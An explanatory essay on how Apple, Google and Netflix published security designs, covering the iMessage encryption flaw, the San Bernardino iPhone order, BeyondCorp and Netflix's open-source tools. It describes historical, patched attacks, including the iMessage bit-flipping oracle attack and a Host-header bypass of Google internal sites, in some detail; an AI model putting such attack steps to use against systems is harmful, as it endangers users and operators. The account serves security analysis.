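The February 2014 edition had 33 pages and added material on the fingerprint sensor, the Secure Enclave (a separate processor that handles keys and fingerprints) and iCloud Keychain, which copies a user's passwords between devices. Rich Mogull, a security consultant quoted in Computerworld's *Apple reveals unprecedented details iOS security*, wrote that Apple could still secretly change the keychain system to read people's passwords, but not without serious legal liability "now that the details have been published". No court had tested this, but the reasoning is sensible, because a company that publishes how its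 product works makes more promises that it could break.

In December 2019 Apple merged the iOS guide with separate papers on the Mac and on an Apple security chip into the Apple Platform Security Guide, according to Apple's *Document revision history* (2026). The guide had 157 pages by April 2020 and nearly 200 in the next edition, according to SecurityWeek. The December 2024 edition (Apple, 2024) has about 300. The latest full edition (Apple, 2026) dates from January 2026. TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide* reports one small addition that March, on how a new laptop without a camera light shows that its camera is on.

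Even at 300 pages, the guide is about Apple's products and the services they connect to. Its chapter on network security explains how an iPhone joins a Wi-Fi network or a customer's private network, but not how Apple's own employees log in to internal systems. The boot process depends entirely on Apple's private signing key, and the 2012 guide did not explain how the company guards it. One exception concerns the special machines that protect backup copies of users' keychains. Mogull wrote that Apple destroyed the cards that would have let its own administrators into these machines, a level of security Mogull had rarely seen at other companies.

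Outsiders can confirm only some of what the guide says. TidBITS argues that Apple could not get away with lying in it, because researchers and criminals examine Apple's products constantly. That argument is strong for the phone itself but incomplete, because the intruders behind Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign exposed in 2023, used a hardware feature that Apple had never documented. The argument is weaker for Apple's servers, which outsiders could not inspect in the same way until 2024, when Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to allow it.

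### The missing protocol

The 2012 guide described iMessage, Apple's text messaging service, as encrypting messages between devices, but did not explain how. Three months later, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, complained in Cryptography Engineering's *Dear Apple please set iMessage free* (2012) that millions of people were relying on a protocol that Apple had never published. Green asked for a detailed specification, even if it withheld a few key details. One reader asked why Green cared, since iMessage was a messaging product, not a security product. Another suggested that people were unconcerned because iMessage would be at least as secure as the ordinary text messages it replaced.

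In October 2013, researchers at the French security company Quarkslab published *iMessage privacy*, a long reverse-engineering study. iTnews' report on the study, *Apple can intercept iMessages*, lists the two kinds of key that each device uses and describes how a sender encrypts a message. The study also showed that senders get the recipient's keys from a server that Apple runs, so Apple could hand out a false key and read the messages. Apple's guide also described iMessage in 2014, with a diagram.

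Green saw a mistake in that diagram. Ian Miers, one of four graduate students who worked on the attack with Green, described the discovery in Threatpost's *Apple Patches Serious iMessage Crypto Flaws*.

Suppose Alice sends Bob a photo. Her phone makes up a random key K and encrypts the message M with it, using a standard cipher called AES in "counter mode". It then encrypts K with Bob's public key, so that only Bob's phone can recover it, and signs the two encrypted pieces with Alice's private key:

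C1 = AES-CTR(K, M)

C2 = RSA(Bob's public key, K)

S = Sign(Alice's private key, hash of C1 and C2)

In counter mode, AES produces a long string of random-looking bits from K, and the phone combines it with the message one bit at a time. Where the string has a 1, the phone flips the message bit, and where it has a 0, the phone leaves the bit alone. Bob's phone makes the same string from K and flips the same bits back. Nobody can read the message without K, but anyone can change it. If an eavesdropper, Eve, flips a bit of the encrypted message, the same bit flips in what Bob's phone decrypts. In this example she turns the letter "c" into a "d":

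| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| The letter "c" | 01100011 |
| String made from K | 10110101 |
| Encrypted letter | 11010110 |
| Eve flips the last three bits | 11010001 |
| Bob's phone decrypts it to "d" | 01100100 |

Eve has to guess that the letter is a "c", but she never needs K.

Designers normally prevent this with a message authentication code, a short check value that only someone who knows the secret key can compute. Apple relied on Alice's signature instead. If Eve alters C1, the hash no longer matches that signature. But she can open her own iMessage account and replace Alice's signature with her own. Bob's phone looks up Eve's public key and finds that her signature is correct. Because nothing inside the package identifies Alice as the author, the phone decrypts a message that now seems to come from Eve.

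### Getting the phone to answer

So far Eve can only send Bob altered copies of a message that she cannot read. To learn anything, she has to find out whether a particular copy decrypted properly, but a phone does not normally send that information to outsiders.

The attack uses iMessages with photos, which contain only a web address on Apple's iCloud service, a checksum and the key that decrypts the photo. When Bob's phone decrypts such a message, it tries to download the photo from that address. In Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the Week*, Green gives the example of changing "icloud.com" to "i8loud.com" inside the encrypted message. Eve registers that name and puts a server there, so she can tell whether the altered message decrypted properly by whether Bob's phone contacts her server.

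Eve can now use each copy to test a guess about some bits of the photo's key. Before encryption, iMessage compressed the message and added a checksum, a number computed from the contents to detect accidental damage. Eve changes those bits of the key and changes the checksum to what it should be if her guess is right. If it is, the checksum matches and the phone requests the photo, which shows Eve that she guessed correctly. Compression makes this much harder in practice, because she has to alter compressed data without seeing the table the phone uses to expand it.

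The attack needed about 2^18 (roughly 260,000) messages, none of them visible to Bob, and took more than 70 hours. Green thought better engineering could cut the time to a fraction of a day. In one experiment, described in Vice's *'Apple Should Replace the Entirety of iMessage', Warn Encryption Researchers*, the team recovered 232 of the key's 256 bits in 35 hours. The other 24 bits have only about 17 million possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Eve then downloads the real photo from iCloud and decrypts it.

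The attacker first had to obtain the encrypted message, which Miers called the hardest part. She could break into Apple's servers, get a court order, or intercept the phone's connection with a stolen certificate. Apple had already made interception harder in iOS 9 by having its apps accept only particular certificates. But its servers kept undelivered messages for up to 30 days, according to the researchers, compared with the seven days given in the September 2014 guide. Bob's or Alice's device also had to be online during the attack. These requirements limited the attack to governments and very capable intruders.

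### How much the guide contributed

Garman, Green and colleagues reported the flaw privately in November 2015, and Apple released fixes in iOS 9.3 and the matching Mac update on March 21, 2016. The researchers presented their full analysis, *Dancing on the Lip of the Volcano* (2016), at a security conference that August.

Few cases link the publication of a design so directly to a repair. A member of the team named the document and the diagram, the team reported the flaw, and Apple changed the product. But the guide deserves only part of the credit. Green cites both Quarkslab's work and Apple's guide as sources for the scheme, and Quarkslab had published the important parts first. A cryptographer who read Quarkslab's study closely could have seen the same mistake. The guide also would not have been enough to build the attack, which depended on details of compression and message format that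 the team had to learn by reverse-engineering iMessage.

The guide probably saved time. It put in one drawing, with Apple's authority, what Quarkslab had spread over a long technical article, which made a missing piece easy to notice. Anyone who wanted to read other people's photos could use the same drawing. The flaw had existed since iMessage appeared in 2011, and the guide described the scheme for about two years before the fix. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw in that time, but the attack is silent and might not have left one.

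Apple could have avoided the problem by asking an outside cryptographer before launch. *Security under Message-Derived Keys* (Bellare and Stepanovs, 2020) pointed out that the original iMessage scheme matches a simple scheme in an earlier theoretical paper, which had already shown how an attacker could replace the signature. Green's team turned that weakness into a working attack.

### Repairs and proofs

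Apple made several repairs. Green describes one, proposed by Miers, in which the phone stores recently received C2 values and rejects repeats. This works because Eve can change C1 but not C2, so every altered copy contains the same C2. Threatpost reports that Apple also stopped compressing the part of the message that describes an attachment.

Another repair changed how the phone chooses the key. The new key has two parts:

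h = first 40 bits of HMAC(L, Alice's public key, Bob's public key, M)

K = L followed by h

Here L is 88 random bits, and HMAC is a standard way to compute a check value from a secret and some data. After decrypting the message, Bob's phone can recompute h and compare it with the one inside K. If Eve has altered the message, M is different, and if she has replaced the signature, the sender's public key is different. Either way, the two values almost certainly do not match.

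Bellare and Stepanovs tried to determine by proof whether this design is secure. Apple's guide did not state exactly which attacks it should withstand, so they first had to define security themselves. They chose a demanding definition and proved that the design meets it, provided that its components are secure and its bit lengths are large enough. They were worried about the lengths Apple had chosen, because the repaired scheme had only 88 random bits in each key, down from 128 in the original, and its 40-bit check value was short. With these lengths, their proof guaranteed only 39 bits of security for the privacy of messages, which roughly means that it rules out attacks taking fewer than 2^39 (about 550 billion) steps. They did not think the remaining attacks were practical, partly because Apple had also begun limiting how quickly a phone decrypts incoming messages, but they recommended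 increasing the lengths.

They could not find out why Apple had chosen such an odd construction over simpler ones. They guessed that it let phones with the old software read messages from phones with the new software. When a guide explains how a design works but not why, reviewers have to guess which parts are deliberate.

According to Vice, the main recommendation from Green's team in 2016 was to replace iMessage entirely with a system that had a formal proof. The team also wanted phones to generate new encryption keys regularly, so that someone who stole a key could not read years of old messages. Apple changed the type of encryption in 2019 and announced a complete redesign, PQ3, in February 2024. Apple's *iMessage with PQ3* says the redesign protects both the start of a conversation and later messages against future quantum computers, which could break the older methods.

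PQ3 replaces keys as a conversation goes on, much as the team had asked eight years earlier. This doesn't show that the team caused the change, because Signal, a rival messaging app, had already been doing the same for years, and the threat of quantum computers gave Apple another reason. The change in how Apple handled review is clearer. In 2012 Green could not get a description of the protocol, but when Apple announced PQ3 in 2024, it also released two analyses by outside academics. Douglas Stebila of the University of Waterloo wrote a mathematical proof, and a group led by David Basin at ETH Zurich checked a model of the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks and can prove that none exists within the model. Neither analysis can rule out mistakes in the code that Apple ships.

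### What the FBI asked for

The iMessage flaw became public during a much more prominent dispute over whether Apple had to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone 5c that one of the attackers had used for work. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get in by providing software that would disable the automatic erasure after ten wrong passcodes, let the FBI submit guesses electronically instead of by tapping on the screen, and add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware required.

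Anyone who had read the 2012 guide could have worked out what this would achieve. The guide describes both the erasure and the delays, and it explains that guessing has to happen on the phone itself, at about 80 milliseconds a try. With the erasure and delays gone, a four-digit passcode would hold out for at most

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. The guide also shows why the FBI needed Apple. An iPhone runs only operating software that Apple has signed, so even an agency that could write the program itself could not have installed it. The order suggested loading the signed software through a recovery mode that the guide describes, and tying it to that one phone by its identification number.

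The match between the order and Apple's guide is weak evidence that the government built its request from the guide. The order does not cite the guide, and the FBI's examiners had other ways to learn the same things. Any iPhone owner could see the erasure option in the settings, and anyone who mistyped a passcode often enough would run into the delays. Reverse engineers had described most of these protections before Apple did, so even a citation in the government's other filings would show only that its lawyers or engineers had found the guide convenient.

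Apple contested the order, and no court settled whether it had to comply. In late March the government withdrew because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. As Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, the design was public and the FBI had the device, but it lacked the passcode and Apple's private signing key. The method that worked exploited a flaw that Apple's guide had not revealed.

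Green's team saw their attack as a warning against building deliberate access into encryption. Miers made clear that it would not have opened the San Bernardino phone, because it worked on messages and not on stored data. But he argued that if Apple's cryptographers, who were among the best in the field, could get iMessage wrong, adding access for the police would lead to worse mistakes.

### Paying for reports

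Apple did not pay people for finding bugs when Green's students reported the iMessage flaw. It announced its first bug bounty at the Black Hat conference in August 2016, with rewards of up to $200,000, but only researchers it invited could take part. Apple's *iOS Security Guide* (2018) includes a section on the program.

In December 2019, Apple opened its bug bounty to everyone, extended it to its other products and raised the top reward to $1 million. MacRumors' *Apple Publishes New Apple Platform Security Guide* reported that the new guide came out at the same time. The timing makes sense, because a description of the design helps researchers find flaws, and a reward gives them a reason to report those flaws to Apple instead of selling them elsewhere. The timing also makes it hard to separate the guide's later effect from the bounty's.

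A company can publish a security guide and offer rewards and still communicate poorly with the people who report flaws. One reader who commented on the MacRumors article had already reported two flaws to Apple. Apple gave credit both times, but it did not acknowledge either report until just before it released the fix. In one case, the reader spent months wondering whether anyone at Apple had understood the report.

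## Google describes its internal access system, 2014–2019

In 2009 intruders broke into Google in an attack that became known as Operation Aurora. According to *Farseeing*, a 2017 study of Google's response by the security company Thinkst, the intruders could reach internal systems once they were inside the company network. In response, Google decided to stop trusting that network, and from 2014 it described its new access system in a series of articles.

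Most companies relied on perimeter security, meaning they trusted devices because they were inside the company network. Max Saltonstall, a Google manager who co-wrote most of the articles, compared this to a castle in Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018). Guards check everyone at the gate, but a spy who slips in with a caravan of food can then enter any room. In an office, the spy might be malicious software that an employee's laptop picked up elsewhere. Perimeter security also shuts out employees who travel, so they have to use a virtual private network (VPN), software that makes a distant computer behave as if it were in the office.

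Google named its replacement BeyondCorp, for "beyond the corporate network". BeyondCorp is an example of zero trust, an older idea that the US government later standardized. A zero trust system decides whether to allow each request based on the user, device and policy, never on network location alone.

Thinkst and the BeyondCorp website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, which the security vendor ScaleFT started, both name Aurora as the cause. In *BeyondCorp*, the first of Google's own articles, Ward and Beyer (2014) don't mention the attack. They write only that Google's experience had shown faith in the internal network to be "misplaced". Saltonstall has dated the start of the work to 2010 and, less confidently, to 2011, and either year would fit a response to Aurora.

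### The parts of the system

Google published six articles on BeyondCorp between December 2014 and fall 2018 in *;login:*, a magazine for people who run computer systems. Blog posts followed in 2019.

Only devices that Google has bought and manages may reach its internal applications, so the system starts from a list of those devices. Each laptop has a certificate, which works like a digital identity card and has a matching private key. If the key is stored in a security chip, nobody can copy it to another machine.

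At first Google gave certificates only to devices it trusted, so a valid certificate was enough to get in. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Ladenheim and King, 2019) describes two problems with this approach. If a company renews certificates once a year, a new security requirement can take a year to reach every machine. And if one laptop no longer meets the requirements, the company can only revoke its certificate, which cuts it off completely. In the design that Google published, the certificate only identifies the device, and a separate system determines how far to trust it.

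That decision depends on the Device Inventory Service, which collects Google's data on each machine. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) report in *BeyondCorp* that the service drew on over 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day, for a total of more than 80 terabytes. Three million changes a day is about 35 a second, at the low end of the 30 to 100 they also report.

The hard part is matching records that describe the same laptop. The purchasing department may identify it by an asset number, the encryption system by its hard drive's serial number, and the network by a third number. When a technician moves a hard drive from one laptop to another, two machines can end up in a single record. A small share of bad records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their work.

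A program called the Trust Inferer reads dozens of facts from the inventory and assigns each device to a trust tier. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and records that agree with each other. Every application has a minimum tier. Google started with four tiers, but employees couldn't work out which one they needed, so Google cut the number to three: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. An employee who wants more control over a laptop can choose a lower tier and give up access to sensitive data.

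Every request from a laptop to an application must pass through the access proxy, a gateway on the public internet. Google built the proxy from the servers that already received traffic for its search engine and other public services. For each request, a program called the Access Control Engine checks the user's identity and job and the device's tier against the application's rules, then decides whether to allow the request.

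### A request from a café

Suppose an engineer in a café wants to review a colleague's code. She types codereview.corp.google.com, Ward and Beyer's example address. The public Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses, directs her browser to the access proxy.

The user's laptop presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The proxy has now identified the laptop but not the person using it, so it sends her to a login page. She enters her password and a second proof of identity, and the login system gives her browser a short-lived token, which the browser sends to the proxy.

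The Access Control Engine then runs four checks for the code review application: whether she belongs to the engineering group, whether her account has enough trust, whether Google manages the laptop and considers it in good standing, and whether the laptop is in a high enough tier. If all four succeed, the proxy removes her login credentials from the request, so that the application can't reuse them, and passes the request on. The application accepts it because the proxy and the application have proved their identities to each other. The engine repeats the checks for every request she makes, and the proxy logs them all.

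An employee working in a Google building would go through the same steps as one working elsewhere. The office network gives her laptop little more than an internet connection.

Suppose an engineer is on vacation with her laptop closed when somebody discovers a critical flaw in its operating system. Google's security team adds a rule requiring the patch, and the Trust Inferer lowers the laptop's tier before she opens it. When she tries to reach the code review system from a café, the laptop's certificate is still valid, her password is correct, and she is still an engineer. But the laptop's tier is now too low for code review, so the proxy refuses the request and shows her a link to repair instructions.

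For now, the laptop can reach only the services that help fix it. She installs the patch and restarts. Software on the laptop reports the new version, and the Trust Inferer raises the laptop's tier again. The change usually reaches the proxy in less than a second, although some data sources take several minutes. She reloads the page and gets in. For a less important patch, Google would have given her extra time or blocked only the more sensitive applications. If she had reported the laptop stolen, it would have had no access.

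Google also had to decide how much to tell people it had refused access. Saltonstall said that explaining a refusal to the person wasn't necessarily safe, because they might be an attacker, so Google built a tool that showed support staff the reason. By 2019 Google was giving employees much more detail, including the data that had caused the refusal, so they could fix problems themselves.

An intruder like those in Aurora would find this system much harder to exploit. A stolen password is useless without a suitable laptop, and there is no internal network to move through. But as Thinkst points out, someone who takes over an employee's laptop can still reach the same applications as that employee. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) therefore call Google's devices the new perimeter in *BeyondCorp*. The articles also focus on applications that Google runs itself, while the company data stolen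 in 2025 was in Salesforce, an outside supplier's service.

### Moving a whole company

Google published more exact numbers about the move to BeyondCorp than about the defenses themselves. It built a second office network with almost no privileges and moved employees' computers to it one group at a time. To find out which computers were ready, it installed monitoring software on them that compared their traffic with the new network's rules.

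A computer became a candidate if the new rules would have allowed more than 99.9% of its traffic over 30 days. If the figure was above 99.99%, the monitor began blocking traffic that the rules didn't allow, and after 30 successful days the computer was ready for the new network. This method could still miss rarely used tools. For example, an accountant who moved in June might find in December that a tool for closing the year's books no longer worked, because nobody had used it during the test.

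Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, report that automatic migration moved over half of Google's devices within a year. BeyondCorp caused 0.8% of technical support problems at first and 0.3% later. The traffic records also showed that some old services Google thought it had shut down were still running, which made them potential targets for intruders.

Some work couldn't move to the new system because it depended on programs that were incompatible with the proxy, so Google gave the people and services involved temporary exceptions. In 2016, Osborn and colleagues wrote that each exception had an owner and an expiration date, and that software enforced both.

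Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues (2023) reported in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* that exceptions had lasted much longer than Google expected. Full-time employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of known problems. Management lost interest after the early success, and a growing number of users, in groups of dozens to thousands, stayed on the old privileged network. The article advises other companies to make exceptions at least expire and require renewal, which suggests that many of Google's did not. Some employees still needed the VPN, although Google had promoted the fourth article in 2017 under the headline *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*.

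A company that copied BeyondCorp from the early articles would therefore have planned for too little cleanup at the end. Only Google could correct that account, because outsiders couldn't see who was still on the old network.

### What Google printed and what it kept back

The articles and blog posts describe how the system's parts fit together, but they don't include enough detail to reproduce Google's own installation.

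| Subject | What Google published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The components and the path of a request through them | Nearly all of the code |
| Access rules | Samples, such as a ban on submitting source code from low-tier devices | The rules actually in force |
| Device health | The kinds of checks, such as encryption and patches | Minimum versions and exact deadlines |
| Exceptions | Their purpose and some typical causes | A full list of the applications involved |
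| Internal addresses | One real example, the code review site | A directory of the others |

The rules and deadlines are the small, replaceable secrets that Kerckhoffs allowed. Google could replace them quickly, so an intruder who had learned the previous day's rules would have had to start again. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's response to a flaw in plugins that came with its Chrome browser. The security team wrote a rule that sent anyone with an out-of-date browser to a page of update instructions, and the rule applied to the whole company within 30 minutes.

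If somebody stole the code for Google's access system, Google couldn't quickly rewrite the whole proxy. The articles don't contain enough information to tell whether the system would remain secure.

The papers contain some useful hints for an intruder. Peck and colleagues mention that for some difficult applications, the proxy temporarily accepted requests without a certificate if they came from the new office network. Google considered this acceptable because a device already needed a certificate to join that network, but it brought back a little of the trust in location that BeyondCorp was supposed to remove. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledge that testing will miss some logic errors in access rules, and that Google responds to a stolen certificate by lowering the device's tier, which can involve a delay. A reader would conclude that old applications inside Google's buildings were worth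 investigating, but the papers don't identify them.

Readers also got little evidence that the system stopped attacks. Microsoft had at least offered counts of security bulletins, though these were a flawed measure. Osborn and colleagues say they believe BeyondCorp substantially improved Google's security. They also say that a larger share of its machines had the latest patches than before, but not how much larger. The series reports the effect on the help desk to a tenth of a percent but gives no comparable figure for break-ins.

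### 765 names and a café

In 2017 Thinkst tested what an outsider could do with the design. It knew from Google's documentation that every internal application had a public DNS name that pointed to the access proxy. Ward and Beyer had printed the result of looking up one of these names. Thinkst ran a program that tried likely names ending in corp.google.com and recorded the ones that existed.

The program found 765, including "pivot", "plato" and "platinum". Thinkst found more in the public logs of website certificates and in links on the pages it had already discovered. It then automatically took screenshots of all the sites, producing a few thousand images, mostly of login screens and error messages. The only site open to the public took bookings for a café on a Google campus. That may have been deliberate, because Saltonstall had used a café menu as an example of something that needs hardly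 any protection.

The articles helped Thinkst know where to look, but probably only a little. Guessing names in DNS is a standard technique, the certificate logs are public, and Google had to make the names public so that employees could use the applications from anywhere. Most of the intruder's advantage came from the design itself and would have existed even if Google had published nothing.

The result is good news for Google, but Thinkst only checked whether access was restricted. It didn't try to break into the proxy or see what a logged-in employee could do. Thinkst thought the findings too dull to present in full in its Black Hat conference talk, and cut some slides. It put the original slides online and wrote a blog post about the survey, but other researchers who found nothing may not have published their results.

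Thinkst couldn't examine the Access Control Engine, but it points out that an attacker looking for a mistake in the engine or its rules has to work "blind", because there is no copy to install and study at home. The attacker has to send every guess to Google as a request, which Google logs. The military-minded critics in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote valued this risk of getting caught.

However, outsiders who wanted to help couldn't see how the system worked either. Green's students could take apart iMessage on their own devices until they understood it, but nobody outside Google could do the same with its policy engine. Researchers had to look for mistakes in the live system, where they could see only its responses.

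### The wrong name on a request

Ezequiel Pereira, a 17-year-old high school student in Uruguay, found such a mistake in July 2017. He told The Register, in *Schoolboy bags $10,000 reward from Google with easy HTTP Host bypass*, that he was bored. He was trying to reach Google's internal websites through App Engine, a service that Google and its customers use to run web applications.

One server often handles many websites, so a browser requesting a page also names the website it wants in a line called the Host header. This name normally matches the address the browser connects to. Pereira changed the header with a tool for editing web requests. He connected to www.appspot.com, App Engine's public address, but named an internal Google site in the Host header.

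This usually failed, either because the server reported that the page didn't exist or because the internal site detected that he had no Google employee account. But one site, yaqs.googleplex.com, didn't check for an account and displayed a page of links about Google's services and infrastructure, marked "Google Confidential" at the bottom. He stopped there and reported what he had found on July 11. On August 4 Google told him that it had fixed the problem and would pay him $10,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Pays $10,000 Bug Bounty to High School Student*, the reward was so large because Google had found variations of the trick that exposed sensitive data.

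Pereira doesn't mention the BeyondCorp articles in his remarks to The Register or in the parts of his write-up that SecurityWeek quotes. His method needed only the name of an internal site and some knowledge of how web servers work. He had reported flaws to Google before. On this evidence, the published design played no part in his discovery, and the bug bounty did more than the articles to bring the flaw to Google's attention.

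Thinkst suspected that a misconfigured access proxy caused the bug, but the published descriptions would also fit a request that bypassed the proxy. In either case, the site relied on a check that never happened. Cittadini and colleagues had warned in 2016 that an application behind the proxy must be able to verify that a request came through it. The sites that turned Pereira away for lacking an employee account had their own second check.

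The design's known weakness is that it depends on a single proxy. Suppose that 765 applications each control their own access, and that each has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. On average about eight are open to intruders, and it is almost certain that at least one is. If one proxy with the same 1% chance of a serious mistake protects them all, the average is still about eight, but there is a 99% chance that none is open and a 1% chance that all 765 are.

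A specialist team will probably make fewer mistakes with one proxy than hundreds of teams would make separately, which is a strong argument for the proxy. A second check in each application helps even more. If the proxy fails and each application's check has an independent 1% chance of failing, an intruder gets into about eight applications instead of 765. Google recommended a similar arrangement, with broad rules at the proxy and finer ones in the applications, but YAQS shows that not every team followed it.

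Pereira later found another flaw, in Google's Cloud Deployment Manager, that let him send requests to internal Google services. Google awarded him $133,337 for it, the top prize in its cloud bug competition for 2020 (Google, 2021). Both of his routes went through products that Google offers to customers. The BeyondCorp articles describe how employees get access to internal systems, so knowing every component in them would have given a reader no particular reason to try either route.

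### Why Google published

Ward and Beyer said they wanted to encourage other companies to adopt similar systems. Saltonstall said much the same in 2018, adding that he didn't want "more Equifax", a reference to the credit agency whose 2017 breach exposed the personal data of well over 100 million people. This motive is believable, though it may not be the only one, because Google's employees and users deal with many other companies and suffer when those companies have weak security.

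Google also stood to make money from BeyondCorp. Saltonstall often spoke about it at conferences, where security managers from large companies would ask whether they could buy it. For a long time he had to say no. In March 2017 Google began selling parts of the design as Cloud Identity-Aware Proxy, which checks users before letting them into a company's applications. When the fourth article came out that June, Saltonstall also promoted the product in his blog post about the article and invited businesses to get in touch. In a second post, *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* (2017), he announced the fifth article and called BeyondCorp the basis for the product.

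By then the research and the sales effort were hard to separate. Saltonstall's biography in the 2016 articles says he worked in the department that runs Google's internal technology, but by 2017 he worked for Google Cloud, which sells to other companies. In 2020 Google listed all six articles on a page that also advertised BeyondCorp Remote Access. The articles also appear as background reading in the notes for the GCP Podcast episode *BeyondCorp with Kiran Nair and Ameet Jani*, an interview about a later product, BeyondCorp Enterprise.

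Google published the first article more than two years before it had a product to sell, so sales are a weak explanation for its decision to start publishing. They are a better explanation for the later articles. A company that sells a system has a reason to describe in 2017 how it successfully migrated most users and to wait until 2023 to describe the difficult remaining cases, even if everything it writes is true. Besides security, it has a commercial reason to keep the code private, because a customer who could install the proxy for free might not pay for it.

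Google may also have published the articles to help with recruitment, though this is a guess. The magazine's readers were the kind of engineers Google wanted to hire, and a well-written account of an ambitious project can attract applicants. But Saltonstall didn't mention recruitment when he discussed the articles in 2018, and nothing in the articles suggests it.

Most readers couldn't build what Google described. Saltonstall acknowledged that it had taken many teams many years, and that few companies could commit the same resources. Companies first needed a reliable list of their devices and another of who did which job, and he found that many had neither. Google had released a few related tools, such as Capirca, which generates network rules from a common set of definitions, but other companies had to write or buy the proxy itself.

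## Netflix releases its security tools as open source, 2014 onward

Netflix released the kind of working code that Google kept private. It ran its streaming service on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and wrote its own programs to secure them. In mid-2014 it published one of these programs, Security Monkey, which it had used since 2011, according to SC Media.

*Managing security for the cloud* (Edge, 2014) reports a talk in which Kevin Glisson of Netflix's cloud security team explained why the company needed such programs. Netflix developers could put new code on the live service whenever they liked, and they ran hundreds of applications on tens of thousands of servers. Inspecting every release would have slowed them down, so the security team built "guard rails, not roadblocks", programs that catch mistakes after developers make them. Netflix also planned to release a scanning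 tool called Monterey, and Glisson hoped outsiders would write additions for it.

A company that wanted its own BeyondCorp after reading Google's articles faced years of work. A company that downloaded Security Monkey could use it to monitor its cloud accounts within days if the installation went well, and the license let businesses use and change the code for free. But the company also got Netflix's programming mistakes. Unlike a flaw in Google's access proxy, a flaw in Security Monkey exists at every company that runs the affected version. Attackers can also install a copy on their own machines and look for flaws without anyone noticing, which Thinkst couldn't do with Google's proxy.

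### Three tools at work

Every cloud account has thousands of settings, such as who can read a stored file or connect to a database. Security Monkey logs in to the account, copies the settings and compares them with its previous copy. It then checks the settings against a list of rules and alerts the security team to anything risky.

If a developer opens a database to the whole internet to fix a problem from home and forgets to close it, Security Monkey records the new setting on its next check, flags it, and shows the old and new versions side by side. Other rules flag problems that build up slowly, such as login keys unused for 90 days.

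Anyone could read these rules and look for gaps. Security Monkey's *Changelog* shows that the rule for detecting access open to everyone didn't treat IPv4 and IPv6 addresses alike until April 2017. Before then, an intruder who had read the code might have opened a server to every IPv6 address without triggering the usual alert. A well-meaning reader could also have found the gap and submitted a fix.

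BLESS, which Netflix released in May 2016, deals with the keys engineers use to log in to servers over SSH, the standard way to control a remote computer. Traditionally, each engineer has a permanent private key, and each server has a list of the matching public keys it accepts. If somebody steals a private key, they can use it until an administrator removes the matching public key from every server.

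With BLESS, an engineer signs in to a gateway machine using the company's normal login. The gateway then sends a public key to BLESS, which signs it and returns a certificate that expires soon afterwards. The servers accept any valid certificate signed by BLESS, so they don't need a list of engineers. If a certificate lasts five minutes, it is useless to a thief who finds it on a laptop that evening.

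BLESS shifts the risk to its own signing key, since anyone who steals that key can make certificates for any server that trusts it. Netflix's *BLESS* (2016), the tool's project page, therefore tells adopters to run it in a separate cloud account that few people can access. It also recommends preparing spare signing keys and storing them offline, so that a company can replace a key quickly. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the code is public while the keys are secret and easy to change.

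Repokid enforces least privilege. In an interview with ;login: (2018), Travis McPeak, one of its main developers, said people do this job badly because a security team doesn't know when an application has changed and no longer needs some of its permissions, and has too few staff to keep checking. At Netflix, a new application started with a standard set of permissions. Repokid then checked Amazon's records of which services the application had contacted and removed its access to the rest.

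Suppose an application makes thumbnails for films, and Repokid removes the application's access to any service it hasn't used for 90 days.

| Service | What the application may do | Last used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File storage | Read, write and delete | Today | Keeps access |
| Message queue | Read | Today | Keeps access |
| Customer database | Read | 200 days ago | Loses access |
| Email | Send | Never | Loses access |

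Netflix's *Repokid* describes a tool that removes an application's access to services it doesn't use. An intruder who takes over the application can then no longer use those services to read customer records or send convincing emails from the company. But an application that uses one action on a service keeps access to the service's other actions, so the intruder can still delete films from storage even if the application only ever reads them.

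If an application reads the customer database only once a year to produce a report, Repokid may remove the permission as unused, and the next report will fail. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Repokid restores the permissions if it detects a failure, but the report may still be late. If the company stops using the application altogether, Repokid eventually removes all of its permissions, which is useful because people often forget to do this themselves.

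### Who used the tools

Public fork counts on GitHub, the website where Netflix published its code, give a rough idea of interest. A "fork" is a copy that somebody makes under their own account, usually to change it. Netflix's *Simian Army* (2012) was an earlier collection of tools, mostly for reliability. Its best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down servers at random to test whether applications keep working. The fork counts below date from 2024 and early 2025, and Netflix's *Repokid* (2017) is the source for the last row.

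| Tool | Published on GitHub | Forks | Last update recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simian Army | July 2012 | 1,134 | December 2018 |
| Security Monkey | June 2014 | 796 | February 2021 |
| BLESS | May 2016 | 224 | August 2024 |
| Repokid | May 2017 | 103 | July 2023 |

Many people who fork a project never run it, and a company can run it without forking it, so these numbers don't show how many companies adopted the tools. Named users are better evidence. The ride-hailing company Lyft used BLESS and released its own program for requesting certificates, as Steipp reported in *Better SSH management with ephemeral keys* (2017). The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization, also published such a program, blessclient. Neither program would be useful without BLESS, so the evidence of its influence doesn't depend on a resemblance between designs.

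Security Monkey got the outside help Glisson had hoped for. The April 2017 release alone credits 18 contributors, several of them Netflix employees. A contributor called supertom wrote much of the support for Google's cloud. Another, sysboy, changed a default setting that had let visitors register their own accounts, a poor default for a program that records weak points in a company's cloud. Most contributors are listed only by nickname, so it is hard to tell how many worked outside Netflix.

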